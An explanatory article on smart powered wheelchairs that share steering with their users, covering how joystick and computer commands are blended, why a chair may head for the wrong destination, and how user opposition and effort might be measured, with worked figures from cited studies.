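# Detecting from the joystick that a smart wheelchair is pursuing the wrong goal

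## How a smart wheelchair shares steering with its user

A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer that can do part of the driving. The computer uses laser rangefinders, cameras or sonar to work out where the chair is and what is around it. It can then slow the chair before a wall, line it up with a doorway or drive it to a destination. People who have trouble with an ordinary powered wheelchair stand to gain most. Argall (2015), in *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, writes that the more severe a person's motor impairment, the harder that person often finds it to operate the machine meant to make up for it. She adds that users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible.

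Many research wheelchairs use shared control, a middle ground between manual driving and full automation in which the user's joystick command and a computer's command together determine how the chair moves. *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* (Xi and Shino, 2020) separates behaviour-based systems from goal-based ones. Behaviour-based systems step in only in preset situations, such as an approaching obstacle. Goal-based systems estimate a destination from the user's input and plan paths to it. The paper adds a continuous type, in which the computer scores the user's driving from moment to moment and adjusts the user's share of control accordingly. A chair can pursue the wrong goal only if its computer steers towards a destination.

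Shared control seems to help. In *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 adults without impairments rode a wheelchair down a narrow corridor, about 25 metres long, around eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. They had 27 collisions in all when steering by joystick alone, 158 when the chair drove itself, and 18 under shared control. The difference between 27 and 18 was not statistically significant, but the participants' share of control fell from 61% to 14%. Every participant used shared control last, so practice may explain part of the gain.

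### The joystick and what it reports

A standard joystick has two axes. One sets how fast the chair turns and the other how fast it goes forward or backward, as *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* explains. The user's command at any moment is therefore a forward speed *v*, in metres per second, and a turning rate *ω*, in radians per second. (A radian is about 57 degrees, so a chair turning at 0.5 radians per second takes about three seconds to turn a right-angle corner.) The motors carry out the command by controlling the speed of each drive wheel separately. The forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, and the turning rate is their difference divided by the distance between the wheels.

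A chair like this cannot slide sideways, so to reach a desk on the left, the user has to turn first and then drive. The joystick indicates only the next bit of motion, not the destination. If the user holds the stick in one position, the chair follows a straight line or an arc. Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues use this in *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair* to project the user's command a short time ahead on their research chair, the SmartWheeler.

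For people who can't use a joystick, Argall describes a straw that the user sips and puffs on, and a headrest with proximity sensors. These devices send signals of a preset size, usually along one dimension at a time, whereas a joystick's signal grows the further the user pushes it. They give the computer much less information for inferring the user's destination.

Joysticks come in two types, and the difference matters when the user and the computer disagree. An ordinary joystick has a spring that returns it to the centre, and it reports only its position. The stick feels the same when the computer steers the chair another way, so the user learns of the disagreement by watching where the chair goes. Once the stick has reached the end of its travel, pushing harder does not change the reading.

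A force-feedback joystick has motors that can push against the user's hand. The joystick on the children's training chair in *A robotic wheelchair trainer* can push with up to 14.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre and a half of water, and does so only when the child steers wrongly. In *Model-based shared control approach for a power wheelchair driving assistance system*, Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2023) fitted a commercial joystick with two electric motors and two position sensors. The torques from the hand and the motors add up, and the resulting angle of the stick drives the chair, which was simulated in their tests. The user therefore feels the computer's suggestion through the stick. No sensor measures how hard the user pushes, so the software estimates it from the stick's movement, the motors' torque, and a model of the stick's inertia, stiffness and damping.

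### Goal-seeking and collision avoidance

The computer's command is also a speed and a turning rate, which can be based on the goal or on obstacles. *Shared control for wheelchairs* (Hauert, 2011) describes a chair by Urdiales and colleagues that uses both. Its software treats the goal as attracting the chair and obstacles as repelling it, and computes a command from the combined pull and push. Thirty hospital patients with various physical and cognitive disabilities drove this chair along a hallway, some also through a door and back, and all finished without a collision. The experimenters set the route, so the trial could not show what happens when the chair heads for the wrong place.

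The goal-seeking part of the command depends entirely on which destination the computer has chosen, but collision avoidance keeps the chair off obstacles whatever the destination. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) lists forms of help that don't depend on the goal, including emergency stops near hazards, lower speed near pedestrians and warnings of kerbs and drop-offs. The SmartWheeler simulates the user's current command over roughly twice the stopping distance and lowers the speed if the simulated chair meets an obstacle. Argall's laboratory chair responds to a predicted collision by shifting control from the user to the computer in small steps, and returns it as soon as possible.

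Suppose the chair is turning left and the user pushes the stick to the right. If the turn comes from goal-seeking, because the computer has chosen a door on the left as the destination, the push is a reason to doubt that choice. If the turn comes from collision avoidance, because a wall is close on the right, the push may only mean that the user hasn't seen the wall or is content to pass nearer to it, which gives little reason to doubt the destination. To distinguish these cases, the software has to track how much goal-seeking and collision avoidance each contribute to the turn, not just the total command.

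### Candidate goals and belief

The computer needs a goal to steer toward, and some chairs have the user enter it. On the CoNav Chair, the user picks the destination on a screen and can then use the joystick to influence speed and direction along the way. Other chairs infer the destination from the joystick, usually starting from a list of candidate goals, the destinations that the software treats as possible. Ghorbel and colleagues assume throughout that this list is known in advance.

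The software gives each candidate a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1 over the list. Researchers call this set of numbers the belief. In a small flat it might be 0.6 for the kitchen door, 0.3 for the desk and 0.1 for the bed, and the numbers shift as the user drives, since input that suits a goal raises its probability. Not all input is equally useful here. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) rests on the observation that commands in some control modes express the user's intent better than commands in others. (A control mode determines which of the machine's movements the user's device operates at a given time.)

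The simplest way to turn a belief about the user's goal into a command is to steer for the most probable goal. The SmartWheeler's software instead scores how poorly each possible action would serve a user who wanted the kitchen, the desk or the bed, averages these scores using the belief as weights, and takes the action with the lowest average. While the belief is still spread out, this favours motion that suits several goals. It also makes the chair slower to commit to a mistake, but the chair will still steer to the wrong goal if the belief is concentrated there.

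Ghorbel and colleagues used a map with four goals to show how much the list of goals matters. When all four were reachable, the chair assisted the user towards one of them. When the researchers moved two of the goals to places with no path to them, the chair assisted towards the nearest goal instead. When they made all four unreachable, the goal-directed part of the computer's command stopped and the user could steer freely, with only collision avoidance still on. They present this as a simple illustration, not a measurement of accuracy, but it does show that collision avoidance can run without goal assistance in a working system.

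### Blending the two commands

The commonest way to combine the user's command with the computer's is a weighted sum, or blend:

u = α · u_user + (1 − α) · u_computer

Here each *u* is a pair of speed and turning rate, and *α*, the user authority, is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the user drives alone, and at α = 0 the joystick has no effect.

For example, a chair might head for a door on the left while the user wants to go right. With left turns counted as positive, the user commands 0.4 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.5, and the computer commands 0.6 metres per second and a turning rate of +0.3. If the user's command has a weight of α = 0.4, the forward speed is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the turning rate is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.02. The chair rolls almost straight ahead, towards a place neither command aimed for. If α is 0.3, the turning rate becomes +0.06, and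 the chair turns slowly left while the user is steering right. The smaller α is, the further the user must push the stick to cancel the computer's turn.

The user in this example is giving opposing input, which is joystick input directed against the motion the assistance is producing. It is also called counter-steering, a term shared with an unrelated motorcycle technique in which the rider briefly steers away from a bend to lean the machine into it.

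Real chairs depart from the formula in ways that change the effect of a user's push on the joystick. Xi and Shino use separate weights for speed and turning rate, because people with severe disabilities drive straight and turn with very different skill. Xu and colleagues blend paths instead of commands. Their software combines the path implied by the user's input with its own, then follows the result while avoiding obstacles. The user's weight is meant to rise with the number of joystick inputs in a given time, but the printed formula, 1 − e^k for *k* inputs, gives zero for no input and negative numbers after that, probably because the exponent is missing a minus sign. With 1 − e^(−k), one input would give the user a weight of 0.63 and three inputs 0.95, so a few quick corrections would give the user nearly full control of the path.

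Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction*, do not use weights. Their chair has no joystick; a person walks behind it and pushes on two handles with force sensors. The computer adds a turning correction to the person's turning command and leaves the forward speed alone, so the person's input always counts in full. The SmartWheeler has no fixed α either. Its software penalizes any action that differs from the joystick command, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference. This penalty can still fairly be described as protecting user authority, but it does not express that authority as a single number.

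### How a chair comes to pursue the wrong goal

A smart wheelchair most commonly pursues the wrong goal because two possible goals lie in the same direction. If the desk stands just beyond the kitchen door, a forward push fits both, and the wheelchair's estimate may settle on one before the user has had a chance to show which one they want. The user may also change their mind halfway. The SmartWheeler adds up evidence over a sequence of inputs, so earlier pushes towards the old destination can still count in its favour.

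If the user's goal is missing from the list, the software still has to divide a total probability of 1 among the listed places, so one of them may look likely simply because the others look worse. Ghorbel and colleagues asked their users to drive to one of the four listed goals at a time. This tests whether the software can tell listed goals apart, but not how it handles a missing goal or a user who changes their mind.

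The action the device measures can also differ from the one the user intends. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) attributes this difference to physical as well as cognitive causes. Xi and Shino report that people with weak physical functions often give input that is too small, too early or too late. A late turn, for example, can look like a turn towards the next door along.

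*Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference* (2021) calls wrong assistance a known issue in shared control and attributes it to a mismatch between the robot's internal model and the user's. The study counted how often a shared controller would have intervened while experienced, healthy people drove without a collision. It assumed these drivers needed no help, so it treated every intervention as a mistake. This measure is convenient, but it includes unneeded help of any kind, and a wrong destination is only one cause.

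### What counts as a goal conflict

A goal conflict exists when the chair pursues a destination the user does not want, even if the user is not opposing the chair with the joystick. Opposing input is evidence of a goal conflict, but sometimes poor evidence, because people also push against a chair that is taking them where they want to go.

The user and the chair may agree on the goal but disagree about the route, as when the chair passes a pillar on the left and the user would rather pass it on the right. Ghorbel and colleagues allow for this by giving each goal several intermediate targets for different routes, so that steering to the other side of the pillar need not count against the goal. The user and the chair may also disagree about timing or speed. *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025) gives the example of a wheelchair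 user in an airport who would rather stop until a crowd clears than go round it. Some of the eight people who tried the SmartWheeler disliked being slowed down on easy stretches but liked it when they were reversing.

Nguyen and colleagues use "conflict" in yet another sense. In their system, a conflict occurs when the computer proposes a path around an obstacle and the user's hand resists the motors that suggest it. The software then gives way and returns to its normal assistance. Such a conflict doesn't imply that the chair has the wrong destination, so a detector that works well for it could raise false alarms if used to detect wrong goals.

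It is not always clear whether the user and the chair disagree about safety margins or about the destination. Ghorbel and colleagues describe a pedestrian who walks towards the chair. They point out that if the chair chooses its behaviour from its sensors alone, the user has no way to indicate whether to avoid this person or approach for a chat. If the user wants to chat, the pedestrian is the destination, and an apparent disagreement about safety margins is really about where to go.

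## What happens when the user pushes against the chair

A user who disagrees with the chair, whether about a pedestrian or about which door to take, mostly has to object through the joystick. If the chair blends the user's command with its own, only part of the user's command reaches the wheels, and how much depends on the user's authority, α. The next few paragraphs use the blending formula, not trial results, to calculate what the user must do to override the chair.

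### Cancelling the computer's turn

Call the turning rate the user actually wants u_d. Solving the blend for the user's command gives:

u_user = (u_d − (1 − α) · u_computer) / α

Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), left turns count as positive, and the computer is commanding a right turn of 0.6 radians per second, towards a door the user doesn't want. The computer's half of the blend is −0.3. The blend also halves the joystick command, so the user has to hold a left command of 0.6 just to go straight. To turn left at 0.4, the user would need a command of (0.4 + 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4. If the joystick's maximum is 1.0, the chair can turn left at only 0.2, half the rate the user wanted.

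The same sum for other weights, keeping the computer's command and the joystick limit as they are, gives these figures (all in radians per second):

| User authority α | Stick command to go straight | Stick command to turn left at 0.4 | Result with the stick hard left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | left at 0.68 |
| 0.625 | 0.36 | 1.0 | left at 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 (out of reach) | left at 0.20 |
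| 0.375 | 1.0 | 2.1 (out of reach) | straight ahead |
| 0.2 | 2.4 (out of reach) | 4.4 (out of reach) | right at 0.28 |

Below α = 0.375, the user cannot keep the chair from turning right, however hard they push. In general, if the computer's opposing turn has size c and the joystick can command a turn of at most u_max, the user needs an α of at least c / (c + u_max) just to go straight.

The limit is worse for people who can't move the stick through its full range. Someone who can push it only halfway has a u_max of 0.5 in this example, so the α they need to go straight rises from 0.375 to about 0.55. Giving weaker drivers a smaller α, a natural way to help them, also makes it harder for them to refuse the help.

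Blending also distorts the disagreement that the software measures. If the user compensates fully for the computer's turn, the difference between the two commands is (u_d − u_computer) / α, which is 1/α times the real difference between the user's desired command and the computer's. In the example, a user who wants to go straight differs from the computer by 0.6, but the software measures a gap of 1.2, between +0.6 from the stick and −0.6 from the computer. At α = 0.25 the gap would be four times the real one, if the joystick could reach that far. A user who points the stick where they want to go, without compensating, produces a gap of 0.6, and the chair keeps turning right at 0.3. Two people with the same objection can therefore produce very different readings, depending on how far each has learned to oversteer.

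The computer's command also changes as the user steers away. On the chair that Kille and colleagues tested, the steering correction grows in proportion to the angle between the chair's heading and the direction of the point it is steering for. Suppose a weighted blend used the same rule, with a correction of 1 radian per second for each radian of error, and gave the user an α of 0.4. If the user held the stick hard left, the chair would turn until it pointed about 38 degrees to the left of the unwanted door. The two turning commands would then cancel out, and the chair would keep approaching the door at an angle.

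Kille and colleagues' chair does not weight the commands, so the person pushing it has to cancel only the correction. A 40-newton difference in force between the two handles commands a turn of 1 radian per second, so cancelling a correction of 0.6 radians per second takes a difference of 24 newtons, roughly the weight of two and a half litres of water.

The blending formula applies to forward speed too. If the computer commands 0.6 metres per second and α is 0.5, a user who lets go of the stick still moves towards the wrong door at 0.3 metres per second. To keep the chair still, they have to hold the stick back.

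### A chair that stops when the user disagrees

Some designs avoid a struggle for control. *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* (Carlson and Demiris, 2012) describes a chair that slows down more the further the user's direction departs from its own. The software gives each candidate goal a confidence from 0 to 1, based on the chair's distance from the goal and how directly the chair faces it. If no goal reaches 0.2, the user drives unaided. Otherwise, the software picks the goal with the highest confidence and blends the user's command with its own. The computer's weight in the blend is the confidence, and the user's weight, α, is 1 minus the confidence.

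It then multiplies the result by how far the user has pushed the stick and by the cosine of the angle between the user's direction and the computer's. When the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the chair moves at half the speed it otherwise would, and at 90 degrees it stops.

If the user holds the joystick sideways, the chair stays still, which is safer than carrying the user to the wrong door. But its confidence in that goal doesn't fall, because the confidence depends on the chair's position and heading, not on the joystick. The user can back up along the planned path at any time, and normal control returns once the confidence falls below 0.2. If the distances are in metres, a chair facing straight at the doorway crosses that threshold about 1.6 metres away. By the same formula, the user's weight is 0.63 at one metre from the doorway and 0.39 at half a metre, so the joystick has less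 influence the later the user objects.

A controller can also go wrong by discarding the user's input. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a mobile robot whose assistance heads for one goal while the user commands another, and points out that if the controller filters out the user's command as noise, the user may end up at a goal they never intended. Wheelchairs face this risk because one purpose of their assistance is to smooth out tremors.

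### What users do with the stick

Before users can push back, they have to notice that something is wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a paper about robot arms, argues that users can't detect a misread goal until the robot's motion clearly departs from what they wanted, and then have to make large corrections. It also argues that users keep steering when the robot has the right goal, because they can't tell that it does. Both points probably carry over to wheelchairs, where the paths to two doors on the same side of a corridor look the same for the first few metres.

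Once they notice, users who want to keep moving might hold the stick at a steady offset or push it to the end of its travel. The arithmetic suggests they will have to, but none of the wheelchair studies described here reports anyone doing either against a wrong goal. The nearest evidence comes from robot arms, where users do counteract an arm that assists the wrong goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had 12 people operate an arm with several kinds of assistance. When explaining their preferences, users mentioned that one system "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal. These remarks describe how the systems felt rather than how hard anyone pushed. If a chair suddenly drops its assistance while the user is holding a steady offset, it will lurch in the direction the user has been holding.

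Users might also jab at the stick. Carlson and Demiris saw something like this, but when people drove without assistance, not with it. Their 21 able-bodied volunteers, aged 17 to 47, drove a circuit of an office through three doorways, the narrowest of which left 10 centimetres to spare in total. A reaction game on a screen, played with the left hand, was meant to distract them. Each person drove with and without assistance, and half the group started with each.

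Without assistance, many participants made rapid corrections, much like bang-bang control, which switches from one extreme to the other. The experimenters saw none of this when the assistance was on.

To quantify the difference, the researchers measured jerk in the joystick signal. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it is low in smooth movements. It was 23% lower on average with assistance (p = 0.0015). The experiment included one experienced wheelchair user, a woman with arthritis and complex regional pain syndrome, whose jerk fell by 34%. Assistance also reduced collisions. Without it, 76% of the able-bodied participants hit something at least once, while the only collision with assistance was caused by a broken castor. Assistance added 3.7 seconds to an average lap time of 32.6 seconds.

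The three doorways on the circuit were also the chair's only candidate goals, so the chair and the driver were heading for the same places. The study therefore shows what joystick input looks like when the assistance is right. Carlson and Demiris didn't test whether jerky input under assistance means that the goal is wrong. Jerky input can also come from difficulty steering, as it did on their unassisted laps.

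The same goes for reversing. Drivers in this study backed up after head-on collisions to line the chair up again, and the wheelchair user had to do so on each of her unassisted laps. Backing up is also how a user escapes an unwanted goal on this chair, but the paper doesn't report anyone using it for that. The wheelchair user's main complaint was that the chair sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision, which is a disagreement about safety margins, not about where to go.

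Letting go of the stick is the hardest reaction to interpret. On Carlson and Demiris's chair, it stops the chair. On a chair that simply blends the user's input with the computer's, it leaves the computer driving, and the joystick signal is the same whether the user has given up or is content. Stopping and trying again is detectable, and in one doorway study a user had to retry many times. But the software may treat each attempt as a fresh start unless it counts them.

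### Reactions the joystick doesn't record

*Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed account of how people react to losing control. The participants were ten residents of long-term care homes in British Columbia, aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already used powered wheelchairs.

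The residents tried three modes. In the basic safety mode, the chair slowed down near obstacles and then stopped. In the steering correction mode, it steered away from them. In the automatic mode, it did the whole task, and the resident could only stop it, either by pulling back on the joystick or by telling the researcher. A researcher close by simulated the chair's intelligence with a second joystick that could override the resident's input, so the team could test the modes without building a fully working system. Each resident did five tasks, such as docking at a table or driving down a hallway and back, three times in each mode.

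When the automatic mode drove residents up to a table, some waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out and tapped the table, although the chair was moving slowly. These were some of the strongest reactions, but a detector that reads only the joystick would have missed them. The table was the correct destination, and the residents reacted because they didn't trust the chair to stop in time. A detector that also picked up shouting could therefore have mistakenly flagged the goal as wrong.

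Other residents pushed against the chair on purpose to see what it would do. One said she was trying to run into something because she wanted to trust the chair. Another, using the steering correction mode, deliberately drove at obstacles and passing staff, and seemed more satisfied with the mode afterwards. Much of the opposing input in the first days with a new chair may be this kind of testing.

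Some residents went along with whatever the chair did. One woman often fell asleep in the automatic mode, and another said she would use it all day long because she was lazy. A third correctly took the chair's abrupt stops to mean she was doing something wrong, since it stopped when she got too near an obstacle. But someone who reads the chair's interventions that way might also accept being driven to the wrong room, particularly if they already doubt their own judgement, as several of these residents did. That is a guess, because the researchers told both the resident and the operator the destination before every task, and the chair never pursued a wrong one.

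The residents' comments about control were fairly consistent. One woman wanted the chair to go where she wanted, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. When spoken directions conflicted with one man's plans, he objected that he didn't want to go back that way, and he said later that he sometimes liked to go his own way. Another man said an automatic chair would have to let him change his mind about the destination. Two residents showed signs of anxiety in the automatic mode and always preferred a mode that left them some control.

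But the same people said they would hand over the driving when they were tired or sore, when Parkinson's symptoms made it hard to move, or when a hallway was crowded. The man who wanted to be able to change his mind also said that at times he had no choice but to use the automatic mode.

The residents' rankings of the modes were also mixed. Ten people ranked the modes after each of five tasks, giving 50 comparisons for each pair of modes. They preferred steering correction to basic safety by 28 to 9 and to automatic driving by 26 to 17, with no clear preference in the remaining comparisons. The overall preference for steering correction was statistically significant. In the hallway task, residents leaned towards automatic driving, but no result within a single task was significant.

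These users seem to accept a chair that corrects their steering, as long as they are still driving. Even then, two of them noticed the chair moving jerkily when their commands and the operator's differed greatly. One man was highly frustrated when the chair helped him too much as he backed into a parking space, which he felt he could do alone.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a variant of the automatic mode that would drive only while the user keeps pushing the stick, in any direction, and would stop on release. Letting go would then be an unmistakable objection, but the user would have to keep pushing the stick for the whole trip.

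Experienced wheelchair users without cognitive impairment have similar worries. For *Design Requirements And Challenges For Intelligent Power Wheelchair Use in Crowds*, Zhang, Eberle and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people who had each used a wheelchair for more than eight years. Most thought it acceptable for the chair to contradict them if that kept them safe, but said it might make them uncomfortable or make them lose trust in the chair. One worried that bystanders would blame him for what the chair did.

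Another participant described how the chair could be wrong about safety. A user might steer towards a wall to avoid a child on the pavement, but if collision avoidance detected only the wall, it would steer back. The participants had watched a video of a simulated chair but had not ridden in one, so they were describing conflicts they expected.

### How long users keep pushing

If a chair is to treat persistent opposition as a sign of the wrong goal, its designers need to know how long people persist. Recent wheelchair studies have come close to recording this but have not done so. In 2025, Xu and colleagues logged joystick use on the CoNav Chair. Under shared control, the share ranged from 4.7% to 23.2%, even though each user had picked the destination and the chair was heading for it. This is a useful baseline because it shows that some joystick input is normal when nothing is wrong. But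 the study reports how much people used the joystick, not whether they were pushing with the chair or against it.

Kille and colleagues' 2026 study recorded the person's and the computer's turning commands separately, which is the data needed to detect opposition as it happens. However, the chair followed each participant's own average path from earlier runs, so there was no wrong goal to oppose. Even so, the 18 participants in the analysis felt less in control with continuous assistance. They rated their sense of agency, the feeling that they were the ones moving the chair, at 4.81 out of 7 with continuous assistance, 5.69 without assistance, and 5.48 when assistance faded out mid-route. Some said that under continuous assistance the chair moved as if it were slightly constrained on rails. If people feel this on their own path, they seem likely to resist the chair at times even when its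 goal is right.

The experiments in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair*, also from 2026, ran with nobody in the seat.

None of these studies measured how long users keep fighting a wheelchair that is going to the wrong place, or how many give up, and no other wheelchair study appears to have done so. The dwell time, which is how long a disagreement must last before the chair treats it as a conflict, therefore has to be chosen without this data.

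## Measuring disagreement and effort

To time a disagreement, software must first measure how large it is at each moment by comparing the user's command with the computer's. Effort describes only how hard, how often and how steadily the user pushes the stick. A user can disagree completely with a light touch of the stick, or work hard at steering towards the same door the chair has chosen.

### Comparing two commands

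A joystick command can be drawn as an arrow that points the way the stick leans, with a length from 0 when the stick is centred to 1 at full travel. To draw the computer's command the same way, the software divides the commanded speed and turning rate by the largest values the joystick can request.

Without that division, the angle between the two commands depends on the units used for turning rate. In the earlier blending example, the user commanded 0.4 metres per second and a right turn of 0.5 radians per second, and the computer commanded 0.6 metres per second and a left turn of 0.3 radians per second. The arrows for these commands are 78 degrees apart. If the turning rates are in degrees per second instead, the arrows are 177 degrees apart, because the turning numbers are then much larger than the speeds.

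Suppose the user points the stick 70 degrees to the left at 0.9 of its travel, while the computer's command points 50 degrees to the right with a length of 0.6. The two directions are 120 degrees apart. Software often uses the cosine of this angle, which is −0.5 here. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The length of the difference is the distance between the tips of the two arrows:

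√(0.9² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × (−0.5)) = √1.71 ≈ 1.31

It can't exceed 2.

The sign test multiplies the two turning commands, counting left as positive, and checks whether the product is negative. The user's arrow has a leftward part of 0.85 and the computer's has a rightward part of 0.46, so the product is −0.39, which means the two are steering in opposite directions. The same test on the forward parts gives 0.31 × 0.39 = 0.12, which is positive because both commands would move the chair forward.

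The three measures don't always agree about which situation is worse:

| Situation | Angle | Length of difference | Product of turning commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 70° left at 0.9, computer 50° right at 0.6 | 120° | 1.31 | −0.39 |
| User 60° left at 0.2, computer 60° right at 0.2 | 120° | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Both straight ahead, user at 1.0, computer at 0.3 | 0° | 0.70 | 0 |
| User 90° left at 0.8, computer 20° left at 0.8 | 70° | 0.92 | +0.22 |
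| User straight ahead at 0.8, computer 60° right at 0.6 | 60° | 0.72 | 0 |
| User lets go, computer 50° right at 0.6 | undefined | 0.60 | 0 |

Two people steering gently in opposite directions (second row) are far apart by angle but close together by distance. A user who only wants to go faster (third row) has an angle of zero but twice that distance. The angle ranks these two cases better for detecting wrong goals, because a wish for more speed is weak evidence about the destination.

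The sign test has the largest gaps. It gives no warning when the user wants the second door on the left and the chair is heading for the first, or when the user holds the stick straight ahead to refuse a right turn. It also reacts to tiny movements, since a tremor of 0.01 to the left against a firm right turn gives a negative product, so the software has to ignore very small commands. The angle has a similar weakness when the stick is near its centre, where a slight hand movement can turn the arrow right round.

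Nguyen and colleagues apply the sign test to torques instead of motions. They multiply the user's hand torque on the stick by the motor torque, separately for the forward and turning axes, and set a minimum size and duration. In their simulated drive, a risk of collision triggered the avoidance motors four times. On the turning axis, the participant's hand pushed with the motors the first three times and against them the fourth, when only the software had detected the obstacle. On the forward axis, the hand opposed the motors all four times. A wrong-goal detector that used only the forward axis would have counted four objections, although none concerned the destination.

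### What to compare the user with

The measures so far compare the joystick input with the computer's proposal, the command it would carry out if the user did nothing. Software can also compare the input with the chair's actual motion, or with only the goal-seeking part of the computer's command.

The user feels and reacts to the executed motion, but in a blend that motion includes the user's command. The gap between the user's command and the executed motion is therefore (1 − α) times the gap between the command and the proposal. In the blending example, where α is 0.4, the user's turning rate differs from the computer's by 0.8 and from the chair's by 0.48. If the chair responds by raising α to 0.8, the difference from the chair's rate drops to 0.16, although the user objects to the proposal as much as before. If the user oversteers to compensate, the gap grows by a factor of 1/α, as described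 earlier, whether the software measures it from the proposal or the executed motion. The chair also takes time to respond to the stick, so a user who reverses a turn will briefly seem to oppose a motion they asked for.

Some designs produce no separate proposal to compare with the joystick command. The SmartWheeler's software, for example, picks a single action after taking the joystick into account. Ghorbel and colleagues logged both the joystick commands and the commands that reached the motors. One participant held the joystick close to full speed for much of a run with collision avoidance switched on. On a run like that, any gap between the commanded forward speed and the speed sent to the motors may come from the chair slowing near obstacles.

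Comparing the joystick with the computer's whole command counts obstacle avoidance as conflict over the goal. Suppose steering toward a door calls for a right turn of 0.1 radians per second and avoiding a pillar calls for a left turn of 0.5, so the whole command is a left turn of 0.4. If the user steers right at 0.4, the sign test against the whole command shows opposition, and the gap is 0.8. Against the goal-seeking part alone, the user is turning the same way as the computer and the gap is 0.3, so they disagree only about the pillar.

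Comparing the joystick with only the goal-seeking part of the command causes a different error. If goal-seeking contributes a left turn of 0.3, avoidance contributes a right turn of 0.5, and the user steers right at 0.4, the user agrees with the whole command but opposes the goal-seeking part. They may want a different door, or they may be steering around the same obstacle as the computer. The readings are easiest to interpret when collision avoidance contributes little or nothing, which suggests giving disagreement less weight near obstacles.

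The two parts are easy to separate when the controller adds them together. The CoNav Chair blends paths instead of commands, so there the direction of the computer's planned route could serve as the goal-seeking reference.

### Disagreement and obedience on working chairs

In *An Adaptive Scheme for Wheelchair Navigation Collaborative Control* (2008), Urdiales, Peula and colleagues define Disagreement as the angle between the user's output and the robot's, with 0 meaning total agreement. They expected high values to go with effort and frustration.

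Thirty-six in-patients of a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, all of whom already used wheelchairs, drove from a corridor into a room and back out again. All of them finished. Disagreement between patient and chair averaged 24.58, presumably in degrees, with a standard deviation of 23.3. Patient and chair shared a destination on these drives, so the figure serves as a baseline. Even then, they pointed in noticeably different directions, and the difference was far larger for some patients than for others.

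The paper defines consistency as how much a user's output varies when that user meets similar situations again. Consistency averaged 12.2 on the same drives. If that is also in degrees, the patients' output differed from the chair's by about twice as much as it varied across similar situations, and a difference of 10 or 15 degrees between patient and chair means very little.

The paper also relates Disagreement to scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognition. It reports that the two are inversely proportional, "meaning that persons with less cognitive capacities agree more with the chair". But an inverse relation would mean that people with lower scores disagree more. The paper later remarks that users with good capacities tend to fight the chair once they notice they are not fully in control, which fits the quoted explanation better than the inverse relation. It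 gives no correlation figures that would resolve the contradiction.

The reference in this study was the whole robot command, including both goal-seeking and obstacle avoidance. Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011) describe that command for corridors in *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation*. The turning rate is the sum of three terms, which keep the chair parallel to the wall, keep it centered between the walls, and steer it away from obstacles ahead. None of these terms depends on a destination, so an angle measured against the command in a corridor mostly reflects where in the corridor the user likes to drive.

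Their chair could also respond wrongly to disagreement, by weakening the user's command when the user objects to the goal. It sets the user's weight by a score called efficiency, the average of three ratings from 0 to 1 for smoothness, safety and directiveness. Directiveness falls as the angle grows between the user's command and the next point on the computer's route. A user who steers away from a wrong goal therefore loses directiveness, and also smoothness if the turn is sharp. Directiveness alone can lower the average by at most 1/3.

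In *Dynamic Shared Control for Human-Wheelchair Cooperation*, Li, Chen and Wang (2011) score the chair's performance in real time with indices of safety, comfort and obedience. They use a minimax method to decide how much weight to give the user's commands, choosing the weight that makes the worst score as good as possible. Judging by its name, the obedience index seems to measure how closely the chair follows the user's commands. If so, a chair that kept turning away from where the joystick points would score badly on obedience, and the method would give the user more weight unless that made safety or comfort too poor. Li and colleagues report that in tests in a laboratory and a home for the elderly, the method adapted to people's driving ability and made driving much easier for older users.

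The study of Rome in-patients suggests another possible reference, the user's own habits. Urdiales and colleagues recorded where the obstacles and the goal were during a patient's drives, and how the patient moved the joystick in each situation. Their software then found the recorded situation closest to the current one and replayed the patient's response. On an 11-metre route, the path it produced stayed within about 7 centimetres of the patient's on average. They aimed to make the chair drive more like its user and so reduce Disagreement, but they built the model after the drives and had not yet tried it with the patients in the chair.

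A detector could instead use the same records to learn a user's habits. If a user always cuts a corner close, doing so again is not evidence of disagreement with the chair. Steering that departs from both the chair's command and the user's habits is better evidence. But the records come from drives under shared control, so they reflect some of the chair's driving style as well as the user's.

### Deflection, time in command and number of inputs

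The simplest measure of effort is deflection, the length of the user's arrow. But deflection mostly reflects speed, because a satisfied user in an empty corridor may hold the stick fully forward. A better measure for this purpose is the part of the push that points against the computer's command. In the first row of the table, that part is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, half of the user's push. The other part is sideways to the computer's arrow, so it neither helps nor opposes the command.

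Share of time in command is the fraction of the trip during which the user uses the joystick. Urdiales and colleagues call this the intervention level, and it averaged 88.22% among the patients in Rome. Xu and colleagues use a related measure on the CoNav Chair called control percentage, based on the rate of joystick inputs. It fell from 61% to 14% under shared control.

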